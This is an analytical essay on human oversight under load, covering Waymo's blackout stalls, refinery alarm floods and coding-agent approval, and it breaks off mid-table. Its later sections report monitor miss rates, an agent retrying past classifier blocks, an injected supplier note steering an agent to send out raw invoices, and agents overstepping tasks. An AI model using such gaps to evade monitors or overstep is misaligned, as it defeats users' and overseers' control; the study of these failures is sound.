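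Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and answers slowed. At 5:14 an ambulance set out for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when Waymo's field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Meanwhile, at 5:32, dispatchers sent firefighters to a building near Grant Avenue and told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocked the avenue completely and held up one of the fire units. The dispatcher who called about it was still on hold at 5:53.

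Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Reports of trouble to the city peaked after that, between 6 and 8 p.m. Some people may have reported late, but a simpler explanation is that suspending the service stops new rides without removing cars from the street. A car on its way to a depot still has to cross the same dark junctions and may send the same requests for help. Service resumed the next day, except in the few areas still without power.

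### What the published figures count

At a hearing on 9 January, a judge asked Waymo how many cars had stopped. According to the transcript, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), the company's lawyer replied that even the number alone was a trade secret. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed it voluntarily. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help, an average of nearly two per car. A summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrongly reports these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

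In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, at least 63 according to SFCTA. A car that blocked a junction for half an hour before driving away would still be included in the 96 percent, and Waymo has not published how long the cars were stopped or where.

Waymo stresses in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been one for every four or five crossings. The true rate was lower, because the count of long stops also includes those caused by congestion and other drivers. But even a low rate adds up over a journey. A car with a 5 percent chance of getting stuck at each dark signal has a 40 percent chance of getting stuck at least once in ten signals.

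San Francisco's records are incomplete in a different way, because city staff were busy with the emergency. Staff identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked the city's public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

The hotline figures are the clearest evidence of overload. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day. The hotline had failed on a smaller scale six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when five calls totalling 38 minutes brought no effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

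### Why 70 assistants could not catch up

Waymo has not said how many requests its cars sent. The queueing model of Waymo's remote assistance can still show how quickly a shared cause overwhelms a team. As before, it assumes 3,000 running cars, two requests per car per hour and 30 seconds per answer. Suppose the 829 cars in the blackout area send requests ten times as often, while the rest of the fleet sends them at the usual rate.

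| Per hour | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from the 829 cars | 1,658 | 16,580 |
| Requests from the other 2,171 cars | 4,342 | 4,342 |
| All requests | 6,000 | 20,922 |
| People needed to answer them | 50 | 174 |
| Requests that 70 people can answer | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| Growth of the backlog | None | About 12,500 |

The backlog would soon grow more slowly, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. If the assistants answer in order of arrival, the queue levels off with about 1,000 cars standing still, some 580 of them in the blackout area. Each request then takes about seven minutes instead of 30 seconds. Sharing assistants among cities almost eliminates waiting on an ordinary day, but during the blackout it makes cars in Phoenix and Los Angeles wait as long as those in San Francisco, unless the company reserves some of its staff for the other cities.

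The real surge must have been milder than the model's tenfold increase. In the model, cars in the blackout area would make almost 5,000 of these long stops an hour, three times the total Waymo recorded in eleven hours. But the 70 assistants already reach their limit when the 829 cars send requests about two and a half times as often as usual.

Ordinary spare capacity does not cover the blackout's surge in requests because managers size it for random variation in demand. When 3,000 cars send requests independently, the number of assistants needed at any moment averages 50, with a standard deviation of about seven. A team of 70 has a margin of nearly three standard deviations, so almost nobody waits. The blackout adds work for 124 people, or more than 17 standard deviations. Chemical plant operators face the same problem when alarms surge.

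Keeping 174 people on duty around the clock would take about 730 employees instead of 290, and on a normal day they would be busy 29 percent of the time. They would still fall behind if an earthquake affected more cars or led to harder questions. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance said at the January hearing that it did not seem possible for any company to have enough remote operators for such emergencies. On these numbers, he is right about permanent staff. On-call reserves would be cheaper, but in the model hundreds of cars are waiting within minutes, so people who need half an hour to log in would be too late to prevent the jam and could only help clear it.

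Growth of the fleet could make the problem worse. On an ordinary day, 383 assistants could serve 20,000 cars, but they could handle only 15 percent more than the average workload, compared with 40 percent today. If a blackout affected the same share of that larger fleet, the team would be overloaded once those cars' requests rose by little more than half. Spreading the fleet over more cities would help, because a local power failure would affect a smaller share of it.

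### When stopping stops being safe

Drivers can usually get past a single car that waits at a dark junction, though it may annoy them. One resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars had crowded the junction outside his home, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up. Each car was doing what would have been cautious on its own.

A car can always wait in a traffic lane without help, but waiting is a safe fallback only if the delay does little harm. The harm depends on where the car is, how many others have stopped nearby and who else needs the road. An engineer who tests one car at a time will not see the last two factors.

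Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, objects to treating such a stop as safe. The industry's standard for levels of automation uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state a car reaches when it cannot continue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the standard should set a minimum for what qualifies. He says a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at level 3, where the system may need a person to take over, rather than level 4, where it should manage without one.

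He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Answering the oldest request first works poorly in that situation, because the car that gets the answer may still be blocked by another Waymo. Someone has to work out which car to release first, and software that treats every car as a separate case cannot do this. Blocked cars also create more exceptions. Waymo's count of long stops includes cars held up behind other stationary vehicles, so some of the stops may have caused others.

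Pulling over to the kerb is a better fallback than waiting at a junction, but hundreds of cars may not find space at the same time. A stopped car also keeps using energy. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes Waymo cars that idled in holiday gridlock in July until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours.

When all this fails, someone has to move the car by hand. By the city's count, first responders did this in at least four incidents on the night of the blackout. They could because Waymo's cars still had a steering wheel and pedals. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) warns that robotaxis without human controls would have to be towed, so a failure of the whole fleet could do far more damage.

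### Was it the software or the management?

Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks and cut the cars off from their assistants, as reported in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo instead blamed the backlog of confirmation requests, which it had introduced as a precaution in its early deployment and which had worked well in smaller outages. At a city hearing in March, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo staff said that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, and that they had kept the service running so passengers could finish their trips. They called the delay in contacting the city unacceptable.

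Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. Waymo's own timeline partly supports this view. By 3 p.m., a car had obstructed firefighters and the company was already calling vehicles back, yet Waymo carried passengers for almost three more hours. Suspending service would have left people with fewer ways to travel while public transport was also running at reduced capacity. But taking cars off the road before the surge in requests for help would have been much easier than afterwards, when every car on its way back could add to the queue.

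His distinction between software and management is less clear than it sounds. The rule that made cars ask for confirmation was software, and it suited a small fleet. Waymo then added cars without changing the rule or adding enough people to answer the requests.

Missy Cummings, who ran some of the laboratory experiments with simulated drones and later advised the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that the event was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she calls on the federal government to regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. A second centre would help if the first one lost its connection, but it would help less with a surge in requests for help unless it added staff.

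The city is more concerned about the next disaster than about who was at fault. It wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises to test them, and data on where and how long cars stop. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the March hearing, noted that one first responder had waited 50 minutes for an answer, when the law, he said, allows 30 seconds. He wants Waymo to be able to add workers quickly in an emergency.

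### Waymo's fixes and the regulators' response

Waymo's systems now trigger an internal alert when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so that managers can act sooner. Staff can also now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars there the context to cross intersections with fewer requests. If this reduced requests from the 829 cars from ten times the usual rate to twice the usual rate, the work in the model would take 64 people instead of 174, and the existing team could handle it.

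Marking a region works because one decision replaces thousands of identical answers, much as a single play directed many robots in DARPA's exercise. But it also removes a check, because fewer assistants will be watching if the cars share a weakness at dark junctions, such as misreading a police officer's hand signals. The measure applies only to power failures. Waymo has added more general ones, including better training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first, but SFCTA reports that the company would not tell the supervisors when it would have more capacity to respond.

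A storm on 18 November 2026 tested the broader preparations. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at about 11 a.m. Koopman had asked for this kind of early action. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

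Regulators have so far asked for descriptions of emergency procedures rather than proof that they work. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion into more of California on 14 August. Commission staff had first asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and they found its answer "responsive" to the question. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout as a sign that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. Staff set the protest aside because another state agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles, is responsible for the safe operation of cars on public roads.

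In September, the California Public Utilities Commission proposed a wider set of rules, the *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which covers exemptions, suspended permits, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles. It has no section on emergency planning, which the city had asked the commission to take up early.

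## Alarm floods in chemical plants and the limits set after them

A few people in a control room can run a refinery with thousands of sensors because they respond mainly to alarms, which sound when a measurement such as pressure or liquid level passes a preset threshold. One fault can set off hundreds of alarms, much as the San Francisco blackout caused many cars to send requests for help at once. After an explosion at a Welsh refinery in 1994, the industry began to limit how many alarms one operator should receive. In a survey of 37 control desks, about a third met the limit for normal running, and none fully met the limit for emergencies.

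### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, and about five hours later there was an explosion. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated. Its *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a "barrage of alarms" throughout those five hours.

The fault behind it was a shut control valve at the outlet of a distillation column, which the control system showed as open. Liquid kept entering the column but couldn't leave, so it overflowed into the pipes that lead to the flare, where a refinery burns off unwanted gas. The drum that catches liquid on the way to the flare filled up. Texaco had earlier changed the drum's pumping system without assessing the consequences, and the drum could no longer empty fast enough. The liquid ran on into a corroded pipe, which broke.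 About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, and 26 people suffered minor injuries.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Each alarm concerned a single measurement, but the operators needed to notice that more liquid was entering the column than leaving it. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes screens that gave no overview of the process and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. A shutdown was the safe fallback, but people busy acknowledging alarms may not realise that they have lost track of the plant.

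### Limits on alarms and priorities

The accident led HSE to look at alarms more critically and publish guidance, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. EEMUA, an association of companies that own and run industrial plants, published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The current edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation (ISA) followed in 2009 with a standard, ISA-18.2, which it revised in 2016.

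The basic rule is that every alarm must call for an action. HSE adds that the operator must have a defined response and enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. A routine message that a pump has started belongs in a log, because it requires no action.

Plants also limit the share of alarms given high priority. ISA-18.2 recommends giving about 80 percent of alarms low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. A high-priority label helps an operator choose what to do first only if few alarms carry it.

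The guides then limit the number of alarms per operator. The table gives EEMUA's two scales as set out by Reising and Montgomery (2005) in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*. They supplied the labels for 2 to 5 alarms in steady running and for 10 to 20 after an upset.

| Alarms in ten minutes | In steady running | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
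| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly too demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Probably too demanding | Manageable, unless several need a complex response |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| More than 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Excessive, and operators will probably stop using the system |

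An alarm flood usually means more than ten alarms in ten minutes. ISA-18.2 recommends that a console, the desk from which one operator runs part of a plant, be in flood less than about 1 percent of the time, measured over at least 30 days.

Some in the industry doubted that the upset limit was appropriate. Reising and two other colleagues therefore studied videos of operators handling upsets in a realistic simulator, and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. If operators should be busy for no more than 80 percent of the time, they need to allow about 61 seconds per alarm and can handle roughly ten in ten minutes. At the stricter 70 percent that Cummings and Mitchell cite for drone operators, the limit would be between eight and nine. At one alarm a minute each, the two operators at Milford Haven could have dealt properly with about 22 of the last 275.

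### Reviewing the alarms on one drum

Plants meet these limits mainly by reviewing their alarms, a process called rationalisation. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) places this review after the company has written down its general rules for alarms and identified the possible alarms. The reviewers then ask what the operator should do about each alarm, and how soon.

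In a hypothetical plant, a pump empties a drum that collects liquid. If the pump fails, liquid keeps arriving at 12 cubic metres an hour. The operator needs ten minutes to notice an alarm, find the cause and start a spare pump. The drum takes in two cubic metres during that time, so the alarm must sound while at least that much space is left. The "level high" alarm sounds with three cubic metres of space left, which gives the operator 15 minutes. The "level very high" alarm sounds with 0.4 cubic metres left, two minutes before the drum overflows.

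| Existing alarm | What the operator should do, and how soon | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Level high | Start the spare pump within 15 minutes | Keep |
| Level very high | Stop the inflow within two minutes | Automate, so that a valve closes by itself |
| Pump stopped | Start the spare pump within half an hour | Merge into one "pump failed" alarm |
| Outflow low | The same | Merge |
| Outlet pressure low | The same | Merge |
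| Pump started | Nothing | Delete and keep in the log |
| Filter needs cleaning | Tell the maintenance team this week | Delete and notify the team directly |

The number of alarms falls from seven to two. A pump failure that used to set off five alarms now sets off one, followed by a second if the operator hasn't fixed the problem before the level gets high.

The "very high" alarm shows why the reviewers ask about time. An operator who needs ten minutes to respond can't prevent an overflow that is two minutes away, so if the plant kept that alarm, it would be counting on a safeguard that doesn't work. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for industry, advises companies to look for alarms that prompt people to do what a machine should do. When alarms are merged, the combined alarm should describe the problem more precisely than the separate ones did. *Principles for alarm systems design*,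 a Norwegian guide, includes this requirement in its definition of an aggregated alarm. It also recommends a separate set of key alarms that operators can still use during an overload.

The reviewers then adjust how the remaining alarms behave. If the level in the drum hovers around the alarm point, the alarm may sound again every few seconds. Engineers can prevent this with a deadband, so that an alarm that sounds when the drum is 80 percent full clears only when the level falls to, say, 75 percent. They can also have the software suppress the "pump failed" alarm while the pump is switched off for repairs. Operators can shelve an alarm themselves, which silences it for a limited time.

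### Whether plants keep to the limits

Reising and Montgomery collected 90 months of data from 37 consoles, mostly at refineries and petrochemical plants in North America. About a third averaged fewer than one alarm per ten minutes, and about a quarter averaged between one and two. The overall average was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, compared with about five in an earlier HSE survey.

Alarm rates were much harder to keep down during upsets. No console stayed below ten alarms per ten minutes throughout the study, and only two stayed at or below 20. Reising and Montgomery could not tell whether those two had better alarm systems or had no serious upset during the study. Twenty-four consoles exceeded 100 alarms in ten minutes at least once.

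These data are more than 20 years old, and they probably make even the industry of that time look better than it was, because companies had figures more readily available for their better consoles. Lloyd's Register's more recent *Alarm management volume 2*, which covers about 48,000 hours on 11 ships, also finds too many alarms during upsets and a great many that were of little use to the crew.

It is less certain that meeting the limits makes operators respond better. The 49-second estimate supports the limit as a measure of what people can handle, but Reising and Montgomery did not test whether consoles with fewer alarms had fewer accidents or faster responses. Snelgar identified improvements that could cut the alarm rate by 40 percent at a site that had never managed its alarms, but this projection covers only the number of alarms, not how operators respond to them.

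Dorgo, Tandari and colleagues (2021), in *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages*, point out that most standards measure the load on operators. A plant can improve its figures on such measures by deleting useful alarms as well as useless ones. A better test would measure how long operators take to find the cause of the same simulated upset before and after an alarm review.

### The 2022 fire at the Toledo refinery

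On 20 September 2022, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey died in a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), reports that one console, normally run by a single operator, had been in flood for nearly 12 hours. It received 3,712 alarms in that time, an average of about 52 every ten minutes. But in January the same console had been in flood only 0.18 percent of the time, and it met ISA's targets in most months of 2022.

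That evening, liquid naphtha flowed into a drum meant for fuel gas. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. and was correctly coloured as high priority, but the control room did not radio the staff outside until 6:17, just after a second, more urgent alarm. The console received 55 alarms in the meantime. Staff later drained naphtha from the drum onto the ground, and the vapour caught fire. The refinery relied on a quick response to the high-level alarm as one of its safeguards. Reviewers assume that an operator can start responding at once when they calculate how much time the operator has, but that is no longer true during a flood.

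The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow into the drum from another unit, the coker gas plant. It showed where the liquid was coming from, and at one point sounded 22 times in a minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve letting naphtha into the coker gas plant stayed open until nearly 20 minutes after the fire began. Earlier, an operator had shelved the two high-level alarms on another vessel as it filled with naphtha.

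CSB concluded that wider use of deadbands and delays would have reduced the repeats. Six alarms accounted for 47 percent of the 765 that sounded in those 75 minutes. Without those six, about 54 would still have sounded every ten minutes, more than five times the flood threshold, so the refinery also needed a way to stop the upset from spreading. CSB thinks that shutting the unit down, or just circulating its contents, would probably have let the staff catch up, and it recommended training employees to stop work during floods. A plant could go further and require a shutdown whenever a flood goes on for long.

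The monthly target did little to reveal the danger. One percent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so a plant can meet the target even if one operator spends seven hours of a single shift in flood. Fleet managers who report average requests per month could miss a bad evening in the same way. CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, including their length and peak rate. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) records that ISA had agreed and provided a timetable, but the recommendation was still open in May 2025. According to CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the refinery now tracks every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes and reviews each case.

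### Where the comparison with software agents fails

Plant alarm limits do not transfer directly to fleets, because they depend on how long each case takes and what else the operator has to do. In the illustrative model of Waymo's remote assistance, each assistant answers about 14 requests every ten minutes. That rate would be a flood in a refinery, but Waymo's assistants have no plant to run between requests, and each request takes only 30 seconds in the model. A team that supervises software agents would have to time its own cases. If checking a flagged agent takes five minutes and people should be busy 70 percent of the time, one person can check about eight an hour. If that person covers 1,000 agents, each agent can raise an exception only about once every five days.

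A more serious difference is that plant hazards are mostly known in advance. Engineers know how much a drum holds and what happens when it overflows, so they can choose the alarm point and write down the response. Even the accident at Toledo had a precedent at the refinery. Liquid from the coker gas plant had overfilled the same drum in 2019, and the investigation afterward led to no engineering controls to prevent a repeat.

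A coding agent can do harm in ways nobody has listed. A monitor may flag its behaviour merely because it is unusual, and no one can say in advance what the right response to such an alarm is or how soon it must come. Reviewers who strictly applied the plant rule would delete that alarm and might lose their only warning of a new kind of failure.

The review method still works for familiar dangers, such as an agent that tries to delete a database. Removing pointless approval requests should also reduce fatigue. Unfamiliar cases need someone with time to investigate. A team can often pause a program at little cost while that person investigates, whereas shutting down a refinery unit is expensive and risky.

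## Coding agents, from approving each action to stepping in when needed

A coding agent is an AI program that builds and changes software by editing files and running commands on its user's computer. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally stopped for approval before each command. In August 2026 Anthropic handed most of these decisions to a second AI model by default for most subscribers, so those users now step in only on exceptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that human testers had caught about one dangerous command in seven, while the software caught about nine in ten.

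### What a permission prompt shows

A coding agent works in a loop. The AI model proposes an action, such as reading a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. A permission prompt pauses this loop and shows the user the proposed command. The user can allow it, refuse it, or allow all commands of that kind from then on. Claude Code's original default setting required approval for every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away.

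If nobody answers an approval prompt, the agent waits and does no harm. The prompt's weakness is that the text of a command often doesn't reveal what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) points out that a project's own script can read a password, delete data or contact the network without any of this appearing in the command that starts it. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the file contains.

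That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports involved both.

### Several agents and one reader

Developers often start a second agent while they wait for the first. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly did this. Most worked with two to four agents at once, most commonly three. They failed to notice when agents had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which window belonged to which task.

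The fan-out equation gives a similar number. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. If the user then needs 30 seconds to read the result and reply, the equation gives 45/30 + 1, or between two and three agents. The estimate is rough because a few stretches of work last much longer.

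Even one agent writes too fast for its user to read everything. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, while an adult reads about five. Three agents together therefore write about 19 to 26 times as fast as their user can read. Most of that text is not in the prompts, but the user may need some of it to judge whether a command makes sense.

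A better display solves part of the problem. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention and summarises what each has done. In a test with 16 developers, those using the dashboard completed 63 percent more short tasks per unit of time and supervised one more agent at peak. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. The dashboard helped them keep more agents busy, which is different from checking what the agents do.

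### Why experienced users stop approving

Many users stop approving each action as they gain experience. In a study of millions of interactions, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

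Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting suggest that these users were mostly steering the work. The most common reasons were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) and to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much (17 percent). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. The comparison may also partly reflect which users stay, since people who reach 750 sessions could have been more trusting from the start.

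The agent also creates exceptions by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

By August, users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent. Anthropic adds that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. But a user can reject a plan because another approach seems better, so the contrast between plans and permission prompts is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks.

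For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who knew of none. This may be because people who use agents heavily both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

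### How automatic approval works

Anthropic's automatic mode replaces most approval prompts with a monitor that can block actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software first allows actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, and actions the user has permitted with a narrow rule. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later in the version history. A classifier, which is an AI model, decides whether to allow everything else, including most shell commands.

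The classifier compares the action with the user's instructions and more than 20 rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. Engineers also withhold the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could hide instructions in them.

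The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the case at length and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

| What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
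| Misses among 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also misses more harmful actions. The 17 percent comes from about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to catch.

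In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. More computing power may not fix this kind of error, because the instruction is ambiguous.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. In the earlier example, fifty agents sent one person 3,000 requests an hour. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the classifier would wrongly block about 12 of these an hour, and the agent would usually find another way without involving the user.

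Letting the agent try again after a block gives it more chances to get a dangerous action past the classifier. If the classifier missed 17 percent of dangerous actions and judged each attempt independently, an agent that made three attempts would get at least one through 43 percent of the time. The classifier would probably judge similar attempts alike, which would lower that figure. A team could reduce the risk further by always calling a person the first time the classifier blocks a serious action. Anthropic says the mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

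### Testing people against the classifier

Before changing the default, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

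People refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent, including 800 that a person had approved. People blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a very small gain for interrupting people about a thousand times.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only the smaller part of the failure, since more than four in five testers approved the command even early in a session.

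Anthropic ran the study itself, and it benefits if its customers accept fewer interruptions. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had no code or data to lose. Developers at work may be more careful, but they would have to be several times more careful to match the classifier. The result applies only to commands whose text looks dangerous, so it doesn't show whether people or the classifier would do better when the harm is hidden in a script.

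Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In some sessions flagged by its safety system, Anthropic found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This happened in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in automatic mode. Users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a separate test by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12 percent of artificial attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

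### Better prompts and fewer prompts

If people approve dangerous requests because the prompt tells them too little, a fuller prompt should help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file, and some steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so only the file's history shows that the user should refuse.

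Each volunteer used one of four prompts and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
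| The same facts, with a summary of the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The summary may have helped further, but with only 20 people per prompt, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they were looking for them in a set where half the requests were unsafe. People are worse at detecting rare signals, which may be one reason Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, did so much worse.

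With the detailed prompt, reviewing 3,000 requests an hour from fifty agents would occupy 28 people full time, at 33.2 seconds per request. The short description would need 14. The detailed prompt is better, but it is practical for a fleet only if something else has already removed most of the requests.

But removing some approval requests doesn't automatically make people more careful with the ones that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a personal assistant through a short simulation of one day. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond them.

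One group reviewed every action and blocked 59.6 percent of the seven that overstepped. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions run and sent the other ten to them for review, including all seven oversteps. This group saw far fewer harmless requests but blocked 53.9 percent of the oversteps, no more than the first group. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They saw about 11 prompts on average and blocked only 97 of 245 oversteps, or 40 percent.

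The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the oversteps when asked. A "never" rule on private data would have blocked every overstep in that category without blocking any useful action, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

Yan's experiment is a poor test of fatigue, because 18 prompts took people little more than two minutes. Some of the oversteps were also things a user might welcome, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone allowed. The experiment does show that people can answer even a short list of requests carelessly, so a team cannot assume that fewer prompts will restore its attention.

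### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to ask how many actions software should pass to a person who gets tired. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

The load is the number of reviews the person has done, and C is the number they can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. Each later review lowers reliability by two percentage points, so at the 45th, when the load exceeds C by 20, reliability is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. From the 65th review onwards, reliability stays at 0.2.

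A guard, software much like Anthropic's classifier, gives each action a risk score, escalates actions above a threshold to the reviewer, and lets the rest run. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one sends the reviewer so many harmless actions that they are already tired when the dangerous ones arrive. Turan ran 125 actions through the model at many thresholds to find the one that let the least danger through.

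| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
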